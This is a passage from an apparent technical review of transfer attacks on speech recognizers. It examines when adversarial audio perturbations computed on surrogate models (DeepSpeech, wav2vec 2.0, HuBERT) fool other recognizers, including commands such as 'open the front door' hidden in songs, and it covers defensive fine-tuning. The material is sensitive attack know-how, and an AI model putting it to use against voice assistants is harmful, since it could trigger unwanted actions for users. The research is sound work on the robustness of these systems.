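When ρ is small, averaging over four surrogates roughly doubles the effect on the victim, the same gain as making the perturbation 6 dB louder. However many surrogates are used, the cosine cannot exceed √ρ, because the part specific to the victim remains unknown. Averaging therefore doesn't help if the recognizers have nothing in common.

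Random variation can have a similar effect with a single surrogate. If the attack adds fresh noise to the audio at every step, the perturbation has to work on many slightly different recordings. A perturbation that depends on the exact values of a few samples will usually fail on most of these recordings, while one that resembles a real vowel will still work. Dropout varies the network instead, randomly switching off different parts of it at each step.

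Both methods average only over close relatives of one network, so any quirk that all those relatives share will remain. Separately trained surrogates are less likely to share it, especially if their designs differ. In Liu and colleagues' tests on photographs, computing the perturbation on four networks raised targeted transfer from 1.6% to between 11 and 46%.

### Five commands hidden in songs

To test their suspicion, Chen and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0, an early release of Mozilla's recognizer, with the same gradient-based method that Abdullah and colleagues had used. They added random noise within a limited band of frequencies, so that the perturbation had to work despite the noise. They chose ten everyday commands, hid each one in a two-second clip of a song, and saved 150 files during each attack.

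They then took the files that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 and tried them on two later releases and on a commercial service from Microsoft. These are the results for the five commands that transferred:

| Command | Worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also on 0.2.0 | Also on 0.3.0 | Also on the Microsoft service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 140 | 140 | 120 |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 13 | 12 | 75 |
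| "open the front door" | 59 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0 | 0 | 87 |

The last column shows results for Microsoft's API. The same files did somewhat worse on Microsoft's website, where only three of the 69 files for "open the website" worked.

On DeepSpeech 0.2.0, the transfer rate ranges from 99% for one command to zero for two others. The 141 files for "where is my car" are snapshots of one attack on one clip, so the 140 that transferred are closer to one independent success than to 140. Three of the five commands transferred to the later DeepSpeech releases, and all five transferred to the Microsoft service.

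The other five commands produced only fragments, all missing the beginning of the command, such as "to my home" for "navigate to my home" and "bluetooth" for "connect bluetooth". Chen and colleagues had noticed that DeepSpeech had trouble with the first word of a phrase, so they put "hey" in front of each command and ignored it when scoring. They say they did not generate adversarial examples for these five commands, which suggests that the attacks failed on the surrogate. If so, the transfer rate among attacks that worked on the surrogate was higher than five out of ten.

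### Does this contradict the null result?

The experiment refutes the general claim that an inherent property of speech recognizers prevents targeted perturbations from transferring between them. It doesn't overturn the finding for the DeepSpeech copies, because its conditions were much easier.

The perturbations were loud, with an SNR of about 4 to 12 dB, so their amplitude was between a quarter and nearly two thirds of the music's. The recording was also a song instead of speech. A song clip may contain few or no words for the perturbation to suppress, whereas an audiobook clip contains many.

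Chen and colleagues also counted an attack as successful if the command appeared among DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or the Microsoft service's top five. For DeepSpeech, this matters less than it might seem, because Abdullah and colleagues' unrelated sentences didn't reach the top ten either.

Chen and colleagues give no transfer rates for files computed without the added noise, so the loudness or the music might account for most of the improvement. They also credit random noise with the success of the CommanderSong files on iFlytek, but Abdullah and colleagues suspected that iFlytek was using an adapted version of the surrogate.

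The Microsoft results are hard to explain by overfitting alone. Across all five commands, 74% of the files worked on the Microsoft service but only 37% on DeepSpeech 0.2.0. If the perturbations had relied mainly on quirks of DeepSpeech 0.1.0, they should have worked better on its direct successors than on the Microsoft service. The files may instead have contained something like a faint, distorted version of the command, which a better recognizer could pick out of the music. That would fit Chen and colleagues' emphasis on strong features of the target phrase, but it would also make these files quite different from the perturbations in a typical attack on speech.

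### Leaving dropout on

Networks normally use dropout only during training. Olivier and colleagues left it on in the surrogate while they computed their perturbations, typically switching off a tenth of the units at a time. To show the effect, they attacked one recording with and without dropout and tracked the loss on the target sentence for the surrogate (a large wav2vec 2.0 model) and for two victim models, one with self-supervised pretraining and one without.

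Without dropout, the surrogate's loss fell much faster, but the victims' losses were clearly worse. Olivier and colleagues conclude that switching dropout off improves the attack on the surrogate but eliminates transferability. They suggest that earlier researchers reported quieter and more successful white-box attacks than theirs because those researchers did not use dropout.

Overfitting would produce this pattern, but loss curves for one recording can't support a claim about transferability in general. Transfer rates for many clips, measured with and without dropout, would be much stronger evidence.

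Dropout did not make targeted perturbations transfer between recognizers trained from scratch. Even with dropout on, the victim without pretraining still had a far higher loss than the pretrained one. Attacks between the two wav2vec 2.0 networks trained from scratch also used dropout, and they scored about as low as two unrelated sentences would. Dropout seems to preserve transfer only between recognizers that already have enough in common.

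In their main experiment, Olivier and colleagues took two more precautions against overfitting. They summed the losses of two surrogates, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and out of 10,000 attack steps, they kept the perturbation with the lowest loss on a third model, Data2Vec. This resembles early stopping, a common practice in which developers stop training when performance on held-out data is at its best.

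The benefit of the second surrogate is hard to isolate. With both surrogates, the attack reached 66% word-level success on a larger Data2Vec model that was not used to create the adversarial examples. In a separate test with 1,000 steps, HuBERT alone reached 69% on the same model and wav2vec 2.0 alone reached 48%, but these are character-level scores, which are more lenient. The combination was therefore probably better than either surrogate alone, though the choice of surrogate also matters.

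Even with all these precautions, word-level success reached only 6 to 7.5% on the four recognizers without self-supervised pretraining. However, both surrogates were pretrained, so the experiment does not show whether perturbations computed on several recognizers trained from scratch would transfer better to another one.

### Drawing on features from outside the surrogate

Another remedy is to fine-tune the surrogate, as *TransAudio* (2023) does, so that its gradient for a given token points towards audio more typical of that token in real data. This direction depends more on the data than on the model, so other recognizers are more likely to respond to it. *TransAudio* aims to delete, insert or replace words in the speaker's sentence, which is a less precise goal than producing an unrelated sentence.

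Jin and colleagues also attribute failures on unseen models to overfitting to the surrogate, DeepSpeech2. Their extra loss term uses a second model, WavLM, to penalize perturbations that lower DeepSpeech2's loss without bringing the audio closer to the target sentence by WavLM's measure.

Adding the term doubled the attack's success rate on Whisper-large-v3 without making the perturbation louder, so the original attack had evidently missed features that Whisper also uses. But the attack still failed on two clips in five, even though any sufficiently wrong transcript counted as a success. The study is good evidence that overfitting makes perturbations less effective at causing mistakes on other recognizers, but not that avoiding overfitting would make those recognizers output a sentence the attacker chose.

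### Starting from a spoken command

The strongest targeted results come from a later study that required an exact match, *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024). Fang, Zhang and colleagues again hid short commands in songs. They used four surrogates, two convolutional networks and two Conformers, and started from a quiet synthetic recording of the command instead of silence or random noise.

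All ten commands worked on each of 16 open-source recognizers, at an average SNR of 19.7 dB. Ten of the 16 were larger versions of the surrogates, but the others included four sizes of Whisper. Judging by their published designs, none of the 16 relies on the self-supervised pretraining that Olivier and colleagues consider necessary for targeted transfer. Such pretraining therefore doesn't seem necessary for every kind of targeted attack.

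Fang and colleagues counted a command as successful if at least one of the files they generated for it worked, so the 100% success rate doesn't mean that every file transferred.

They also varied the number of surrogates. Average success was 81% with one, 99% with two and 100% with four. The perturbations computed on four surrogates were 5.4 dB quieter than those from one. That is close to the 6 dB that the averaging model gives when recognizers share little. The agreement may be a coincidence, though, because the model describes a single small step and this attack takes many.

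The attack succeeds 81% of the time with a single surrogate, far more often than attacks between the DeepSpeech copies, so the ensemble can't be the main reason for the high rates. A more likely reason is that the perturbation starts as speech. An ordinary attack can use any perturbation that lowers the surrogate's loss, whereas this one begins with sounds that every English recognizer has learned to transcribe. The perturbation therefore has features that the victim models share, and further optimization makes it quieter.

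The differences between victims support this explanation. The files that worked on the smallest of the four Whisper models had an average SNR of 17.9 dB, against 23.7 dB for the largest and most accurate. More accurate recognizers seem to have picked up fainter traces of the command, as the Microsoft service may have done in the earlier experiment. But similarity to the surrogates still mattered, since the medium-sized Conformers, which were closest in size to the surrogates, responded to quieter perturbations than the larger, more accurate ones.

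It's debatable whether these files count as adversarial examples in the usual sense, because the commands were hard to understand but often not completely hidden. Fang and colleagues played some of the files to 38 people, who recognized only 4% of the commands after hearing the audio twice through loudspeakers, but 23% with headphones. The listeners also reported background speech in nearly half of the headphone trials.

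### What better optimization cannot recover

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (October 2026) made a comparison that gives an idea of how much of a perturbation's effect depends on one particular network. They fine-tuned public recognizers with a defense against adversarial examples, then trained a second copy of each on the same data, changing only the random seed, and used that copy as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted, with the SNR fixed at 27 dB.

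Perturbations computed directly on the victim gave it a WER of 55 to 61%, depending on the model and language. Those computed on the copy gave 45 to 53%, about 8 to 9 percentage points lower. The Polish version of Whisper-medium had a WER of 12% on clean speech, so the copy reproduced about four fifths of the errors added by the direct attack. Nafez and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to differences that developed during training.

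Both copies started from the same public model, so the loss might be larger between networks trained from scratch. Nafez and colleagues also didn't test targeted attacks, where the same loss could matter far more because it would compound from word to word.

Overfitting to one surrogate also doesn't explain every failure of untargeted attacks. *Hearing the Unspoken* reports substantial transfer between CTC recognizers with self-supervised pretraining, but no transfer from those recognizers to Whisper. Giving the attack the true transcript didn't help, nor did switching to a universal noise or replacing wav2vec 2.0 with HuBERT as the surrogate. The paper concludes that overfitting to one method or surrogate isn't the cause and suggests that Whisper's design may be, partly because its encoder can use the clean audio on both sides of the three seconds that the attack perturbs.

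That conclusion is a little too strong, because wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT are closely related, and replacing one with the other would not remove a quirk they share. Liao and colleagues also transferred untargeted perturbations in the other direction, from Whisper to these two models, by changing speech features throughout the clip. So transfer between these model families may still depend on the attack.

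An ordinary attack may fail to transfer because it relies on quirks of the surrogate, and better optimization can sometimes fix this. With loud perturbations and short commands hidden in music, it can make a recognizer of a different design output the whole command. It has not done the same for a long, unrelated sentence hidden in speech at an SNR of about 30 dB when the victim lacked self-supervised pretraining. A more direct test would be to compute perturbations on eight of the DeepSpeech copies, with noise and dropout, and try them on the ninth at the original loudness. If whole sentences still failed to transfer, the ninth network probably shares too few features with the others for any surrogate-based attack to work.

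## Training data, architecture and shared pretraining

Some recognizers share enough features for an attack targeting a long, unrelated sentence to transfer at an SNR of 30 dB. When Olivier and colleagues showed this in 2022, the surrogates and every victim that output much of the target sentence had undergone self-supervised pretraining. They also had nearly the same architecture, and most had been trained on audiobooks, so any of these similarities could explain the transfer.

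### Learning from speech without transcripts

Transcribed speech is expensive to collect, but self-supervised pretraining lets a network learn from untranscribed recordings, which are plentiful. It hides parts of the recordings and trains the network to identify what is missing. wav2vec 2.0 hides some of the vectors that its convolutional layers compute from the waveform. For each hidden vector, the Transformer has to pick the right content from 101 candidates, 100 of which come from other hidden positions in the same recording.

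Let c be the Transformer's output at the gap, q₀ the correct candidate, and q₁ to q₁₀₀ the wrong ones. If s is the cosine similarity between two vectors, the main part of the loss is

L = −log( exp(s(c, q₀)/0.1) / Σⱼ exp(s(c, qⱼ)/0.1) )

where the sum runs over all 101 candidates. A network that can't tell the candidates apart has a loss of log 101, or about 4.6. If c has a similarity of 0.9 to the correct candidate and 0.1 to each wrong one, the correct candidate gets a probability of 97% and the loss falls to about 0.03.

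Other models learn to predict different things about the hidden audio. For HuBERT, a clustering algorithm first groups short stretches of sound, and the network learns to predict which cluster a hidden stretch belongs to. Data2Vec predicts vectors that encode both the hidden stretch and the sound around it. WavLM also learns to remove noise.

After pretraining, developers add an output layer for characters and fine-tune the network with CTC loss on transcribed speech. Fine-tuning requires few transcripts. The Base version of wav2vec 2.0, which has 12 Transformer layers and about 90 million weights, reaches a WER of 11.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings after fine-tuning on ten hours of speech. The Large version has 24 layers and 300 million weights. The related models have nearly the same sizes, and HuBERT also has an XLarge version with 48 layers and a billion weights.

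### Whole sentences on pretrained victims

Olivier and colleagues attacked 85 LibriSpeech clips, each three to seven seconds long. They used 13 target sentences from other audiobook recordings, such as "What can this mean she said to herself", and gave each clip the target closest in length to its transcript. Their surrogates were the Large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Both had been trained first on Libri-Light, which contains 60,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, and then on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech.

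They tried the finished audio on 12 victims. Word-level targeted success was 6 to 7.5% on the four without self-supervised pretraining. On the other eight, it was much higher:

| Victim | Audio used for pretraining | Targeted success | Without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Libri-Light | 81% | 64% |
| Data2Vec Large | LibriSpeech | 66% | 57% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 56% | 44% |
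| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | LibriSpeech | 54% | 42% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | LibriSpeech | 51% | 41% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | LibriSpeech | 50% | 40% |
| WavLM Base | Libri-Light and two other collections | 22% | not reported |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 20% | not reported |

The attack scored 87 to 88% on the surrogates themselves. Untargeted success was 100% on all eight victims, including the two that output only a fifth of the target.

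These are word-level scores, whereas the zeros for DeepSpeech count only complete sentences, so 81% and 0% are not directly comparable. The four victim models without self-supervised pretraining also have word-level scores, and the gap remains when those are used instead.

The drop from 50% or more to about 20% is partly due to language models. Olivier and colleagues added one wherever it was available, but their comparison of scores with and without one leaves out WavLM and the Common Voice model, which probably had none. It is therefore fairer to compare the scores of about 20% with the six scores without a language model, which range from 40 to 64%, and even the lowest of these is nearly twice as high.

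Olivier and colleagues point out that the six most vulnerable models were pretrained on the same kind of audio as the surrogates, while the other two were pretrained on different data. That is a reasonable explanation for the Common Voice model's resistance, but not for WavLM's. WavLM's pretraining data included Libri-Light, so it contained all the audio used to pretrain the surrogates, plus other audio. WavLM was also trained to remove noise, which may better explain its resistance. When Olivier and colleagues made the perturbations louder, at an SNR of 22 dB, the attack's success rate rose from 20% to 36% on the Common Voice model, but only from 22% to 23% on WavLM. The two models may therefore resist the attack for different reasons.

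### The same architecture without pretraining

The 12 victims differ in too many ways to show that pretraining is the cause. Olivier and colleagues therefore trained Base and Large wav2vec 2.0 networks without pretraining, using only the 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech. They compared these with pretrained networks of the same sizes, using every network as both surrogate and victim. The attack was simpler than before, with a single surrogate and 1,000 steps instead of 10,000.

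| Surrogate and victim | Targeted success, characters | Targeted success, words |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained weights, different fine-tuning | 43–81% | 18–45% |
| Both pretrained, but separately | 25–47% | 0–11% |
| Pretrained surrogate, from-scratch victim | 7–11% | 0% |
| From-scratch surrogate, pretrained victim | 2–4% | 0% |
| Both from scratch | 19–23% | 0% |

The second and third rows include only surrogates fine-tuned on all 960 hours. Olivier and colleagues give slightly different ranges in their text. For example, they give 4 to 8% for pretrained surrogates and from-scratch victims, but their table has values up to 11%.

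With the architecture held fixed, character-level scores were clearly highest when both networks were pretrained, but hardly any complete words transferred unless the networks also shared their pretrained weights. The comparison that isolates pretraining therefore shows a much weaker effect than the 50 to 81% in the main experiment, which also depended on a stronger attack and the choice of surrogates. HuBERT Large was by far the best single surrogate. With the same 1,000 steps, its perturbations had a word-level success of 39% on the Large wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on Libri-Light and 55% on HuBERT XLarge.

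The scores at the bottom of the table, 2 to 4%, are lower than the 15 to 20% that two random sentences score at the character level. This is probably because the clips in this experiment could last up to 14 seconds. Someone reading aloud can easily say 35 words in that time, while the longest target had 21. If the perturbation has no effect, the victim outputs the long original sentence, and all the extra characters count as errors against the shorter target, which can reduce the score to zero.

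This also makes the 19 to 23% between from-scratch networks hard to interpret. The perturbations may have pushed the victim slightly towards the target, or they may only have made its output shorter and more garbled. A score for the unperturbed clips would help distinguish these explanations. The 25 to 47% between pretrained networks is above chance under either explanation.

### Were the from-scratch networks too weak?

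The from-scratch networks were also poor recognizers, with WERs of 9.1% for the Large version and 11.3% for the Base. Baevski and colleagues had reported 3.0% for a Large network without pretraining, but Olivier and colleagues could not reproduce that result. They therefore added two pretrained Base networks with deliberately little fine-tuning. One was fine-tuned on ten hours of transcripts and had a WER of 11.1%, and the other was fine-tuned on one hour and had a WER of 24.5%.

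These weak networks were about as vulnerable to attack as the good ones. Perturbations computed on the pretrained Large networks scored 37 to 43% on them, compared with 7 to 11% on the from-scratch networks. Poor accuracy therefore doesn't explain why the attacks mostly failed on the from-scratch networks. The main experiment supports this, because three of the four victims without self-supervised pretraining had WERs between 2.3 and 3.5% and still output hardly any of the target.

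The weak networks were very poor surrogates despite their pretraining. The version with ten hours of transcripts scored 13% on one pretrained Large network and 6% on the other, and the version with one hour scored 8% and 3%. A surrogate trained from scratch, with about the same accuracy as the ten-hour version, scored 2 to 3%.

Olivier and colleagues conclude that transfer requires self-supervised pretraining in both the surrogate and the victim. Their evidence is good for victims, but the surrogates without pretraining were also less accurate, so either difference could explain the poor transfer. Examples made on a from-scratch network with a WER of 3% might have transferred better. The commands that Fang and colleagues hid in songs transferred to victims without self-supervised pretraining, though those perturbations were louder and started from synthetic speech.

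### Which recordings the networks learned from

Sharing transcribed training data is not enough for transfer. Three of the four victims without self-supervised pretraining were trained on the same 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech audio as the surrogates. The DeepSpeech copies also had identical training data.

The audio used for pretraining might matter more. Olivier and colleagues compared two Large wav2vec 2.0 surrogates, one pretrained on the 60,000 hours of Libri-Light and the other on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. Attacks made on the Libri-Light surrogate transferred better to four of five victims, with character-level success 13 to 22 percentage points higher. They conclude that more pretraining data makes a better surrogate. But after 1,000 steps, the attack's character-level success was 97% on the Libri-Light surrogate and only 67% on the LibriSpeech one, so part of the difference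 in transfer may arise because the attack on the LibriSpeech surrogate had not finished.

Perturbations computed on the Libri-Light version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 57% on the Common Voice model, higher than on any other victim. This result is more surprising because Common Voice consists of short sentences that volunteers record on their own devices, so it sounds quite different from an audiobook. In the opposite direction, perturbations computed on the Common Voice model scored only 8 to 12% on the other pretrained networks, although they scored 97% on the Common Voice model itself.

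Different pretraining data therefore doesn't prevent perturbations from transferring to a victim model, at least at the character level. Transfer in the opposite direction may have failed because of the data, or because the Common Voice model, with a WER of 7.7% on LibriSpeech, was another weak surrogate. One such model isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Do pretrained networks rely on the same features?

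Olivier and colleagues attribute the effect of pretraining to overlap in the features that models learn. The idea comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes two kinds of useful patterns in training data. Robust features remain useful after a small perturbation, while non-robust features are just as real but easy to alter. An attacker changes the non-robust features, and the perturbation transfers if the victim model has learned to use the same ones.

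Speech is so redundant that people can follow a recording even with most of its frequencies filtered out. A speech recognizer can therefore use many different sets of features, and two networks with the same design may rely on different patterns if they only have to produce the right transcript. A network that has to reconstruct hidden parts of the audio needs far more of the patterns, including those that a transcript doesn't depend on. Olivier and colleagues argue that two networks trained this way should have more features in common.

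A toy calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose speech contains 100 useful patterns. Each from-scratch network relies on 20 of them, chosen at random, and each pretrained network relies on 80. If a target sentence requires the attack to exploit three patterns, the chance that a second network uses all three is about

two from-scratch networks: 0.2³ = 0.8%
two pretrained networks: 0.8³ = 51%

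With ten patterns, the chance is 11% for the pretrained pair but about one in ten million for the from-scratch pair. This fits the finding that the transfer of precise targets depends heavily on how similar the two networks are.

Perturbations made on a from-scratch surrogate and tested on a pretrained victim had the lowest scores in the experiment, at 2 to 4%. This contradicts the toy model, which predicts that they should transfer about as well as perturbations between two pretrained networks, because most of the surrogate's 20 patterns should be among the 80 that the victim uses.

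The low transfer scores may be due to the poor accuracy of the from-scratch surrogates. Alternatively, pretrained networks may learn only some of the features, but similar ones, because they solve similar tasks on similar audio. The from-scratch networks would then share few features with them, which would explain the low scores in both directions.

Transfer between two pretrained networks depends on direction, which overlap alone also can't explain. Perturbations computed on HuBERT Large scored 69% on Data2Vec Large, but those computed on Data2Vec Large scored only 30% on HuBERT Large. Both recognizers had a WER of 1.9%, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference. In the formula from Demontis and colleagues, the cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry would have to come from a difference in how sensitive the two victims are, or from something that happens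 over the many steps of the attack.

Olivier and colleagues say that measuring feature overlap would be difficult. Identifying exactly which features a network uses is hard, but they had the weights of all these networks and could easily have computed the cosine between their gradients on the same recordings, both for pairs of pretrained networks and for pairs trained from scratch. Equally low cosines in both groups would count against the simplest version of the hypothesis, though a much higher cosine between pretrained networks would not prove the hypothesis.

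The closest existing measurement comes from Kelly and Chockler, who tested whether audio classifiers accept each other's minimal signals, the few frequencies that one classifier needs for its answer. Their classifiers were all fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models. The three that detected computer-generated voices were all fine-tuned from wav2vec 2.0 on the same data. On recordings from that dataset, one detector accepted 19 to 88% of another's minimal signals. Across their tasks, Kelly and Chockler saw no sign that classifiers based on the same pretrained model agreed more often than others did.

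This is a reason not to assume that pretrained models always use the same cues. But it doesn't directly test the overlap hypothesis, because the study had no classifiers trained from scratch for comparison, and a network can be sensitive to a frequency that isn't necessary for its answer.

### Descendants of one model

Developers often download the same pretrained model and fine-tune it for different purposes, so two recognizers can share a pretrained model as well as a pretraining method. The *CommanderSong* files that worked on iFlytek may have been an early case of such sharing, but the link between iFlytek's recognizer and the Kaldi surrogate is a guess.

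With public models, the ancestry is known. Olivier and Raj took the Base version of wav2vec 2.0 as it was after pretraining, before it had learned to write any text. They looked for perturbations that changed its internal description of the recording as much as possible:

maximize ‖c(x + δ) − c(x)‖²

where c(x) is now the full sequence of Transformer outputs for recording x. They then played the audio to recognizers that did or didn't descend from this model. The figures are word error rates against the correct transcript:

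| Victim | Clean speech | SNR of 30 dB | SNR of 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours of transcripts | 3.5% | 49% | 96% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours of transcripts | 6.3% | 29% | 82% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 2.9% | 3.4% | 10% |
| Recurrent encoder-decoder | 5.0% | 6.9% | 23% |
| Transformer encoder-decoder | 4.1% | 4.1% | 8.4% |

Only the two descendants made many more mistakes at 30 dB. The Large version of wav2vec 2.0 had the same kind of pretraining and nearly the same design, but started from different weights and was hardly affected. For this untargeted attack, inherited weights mattered far more than a shared pretraining method.

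Targeted attacks gave a less clear-cut result. Olivier and Raj ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 100 clips, with three possible target sentences. Word-level success between the two models derived from the Base model was 52% in one direction and 39% in the other. It was 37% from the Large model to a Base model, which shared no weights, but only 9% from Base to Large. Between recognizers without self-supervised pretraining, it was at most 14%. Shared weights evidently help, but part of the target can transfer without them.

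In October 2026, Nafez and colleagues tested inheritance on a larger scale with untargeted attacks. They started from four public multilingual models. These were two versions of Whisper, a Large wav2vec 2.0 model, and MMS, which has a billion weights and covers more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They then computed perturbations on the original models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and tested them on the fine-tuned versions.

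The attack raised the average WER of the fine-tuned recognizers from 16.4% on clean speech to 92.6%, with a range of 68 to 110% across the 12 combinations of model and language. On the public models they were fine-tuned from, which the attack had used, the average rose from 24.5% to about 136%. The perturbations therefore added about two thirds as many errors to the fine-tuned recognizers as to the public models.

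Nafez and colleagues also fine-tuned one Whisper model and the wav2vec 2.0 model on up to 1,000 hours of Polish parliamentary debates. Increasing the training data from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by only 4 to 5 percentage points, leaving it at about 82%. This supports Abdullah and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning hardly moves a network's decision boundaries.

Whisper was trained on transcribed speech rather than by filling in gaps, yet its descendants were about as vulnerable as the others. Inherited weights can therefore carry vulnerabilities from one recognizer to another without self-supervised pretraining. However, the average WER doesn't show how much of the damage depends on ancestry, because some of the perturbations might also disrupt unrelated recognizers. Olivier and Raj's comparison is more informative here because it included victim models with other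 ancestors.

A high WER also doesn't mean that an attacker controls the output. In one example from Nafez and colleagues, the speaker says in Portuguese that a train arrived ten minutes late, but Whisper outputs a subtitle credit for an online community and a thank-you to the viewer for watching. The output is fluent, but the attacker didn't choose it. When the perturbation hides the speech, Whisper's decoder can continue with text that is likely regardless of the audio. The CTC recognizers more often broke words into misspelled fragments.

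As a defense, Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned each recognizer on perturbed recordings, including ones that fool the public model it came from, and penalized changes in its internal representation of the sound. The average WER under attack fell from 92.6% to 27.8%, while the WER on clean speech rose from 16.4% to 18.9%. Fine-tuning thus removed most of the inherited weakness with little loss of accuracy, as one would expect if the attack exploits shared non-robust features that are useful for transcription but not essential.

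### Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper

The wav2vec 2.0 networks trained from scratch show that a shared architecture is not enough for transfer. The experiments by Olivier and colleagues can't show whether it is necessary, because the eight pretrained victims all had nearly the same design as the surrogates.

*Hearing the Unspoken*, from June 2026, compared victims with different designs, using an untargeted attack meant for live speech. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, a network listens to the first one to four seconds of a recording, receives a language model's guess at the next words, and generates three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB. Its developers trained it against one recognizer and tried the noise on others:

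| Recognizer used for training | Victim | WER on clean speech | WER under attack | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT | about 2% | 5.0–19.1% | 11.3% |
| HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | about 2% | 3.9–12.0% | 8.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper-small | about 4% | 4.1–4.9% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT | Whisper-small | about 4% | 4.1–5.2% | 4.4% |

The ranges cover 12 combinations of input duration and delay before the network added noise. The WERs look low partly because they include the unperturbed part of each recording. Within the three perturbed seconds, the median WER reached 56% on HuBERT in the best case but was 0% on Whisper in every case. White noise of the same loudness changed wav2vec 2.0's WER by no more than 0.2 percentage points, so loudness alone doesn't explain the mistakes.

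*Hearing the Unspoken* attributes the failure on Whisper to its architecture, which has a log-mel front end and an autoregressive decoder. But Whisper's training also differs from that of the other two models. It was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech in many languages, whereas wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were pretrained on untranscribed audio and then fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Any of these differences could have stopped the perturbations from transferring, and the experiment changed all of them together.

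Results from Olivier and colleagues suggest that an encoder-decoder design alone does not block untargeted perturbations. Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT raised the WER of Speech2Text, an encoder-decoder without self-supervised pretraining, from 3.5% on clean speech to 63%, even though they were 10 dB quieter than those in *Hearing the Unspoken*. Olivier and colleagues optimized their perturbations over 10,000 steps with access to the whole clip, while the network in *Hearing the Unspoken* had to generate noise for live speech in a single pass, without access to the words it would cover. That weaker attack may not have been strong enough for Whisper. The attack on WavLM features by Liao and colleagues, which transferred from Whisper to wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, also suggests that the boundary between the two families is not absolute.

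The output stage seems to matter more for targeted attacks, which mostly failed to transfer from Olivier and Raj's recurrent CTC recognizer to the attention-based one with the same encoder weights. But that encoder had no self-supervised pretraining. Someone could repeat the test with a pretrained wav2vec 2.0 encoder, attacking the usual CTC version and trying the results on a version with an attention decoder. If whole sentences transferred, that would mean shared pretraining can overcome a difference in output stage. If not, the successful transfer between wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Data2Vec would depend partly on all three using CTC.
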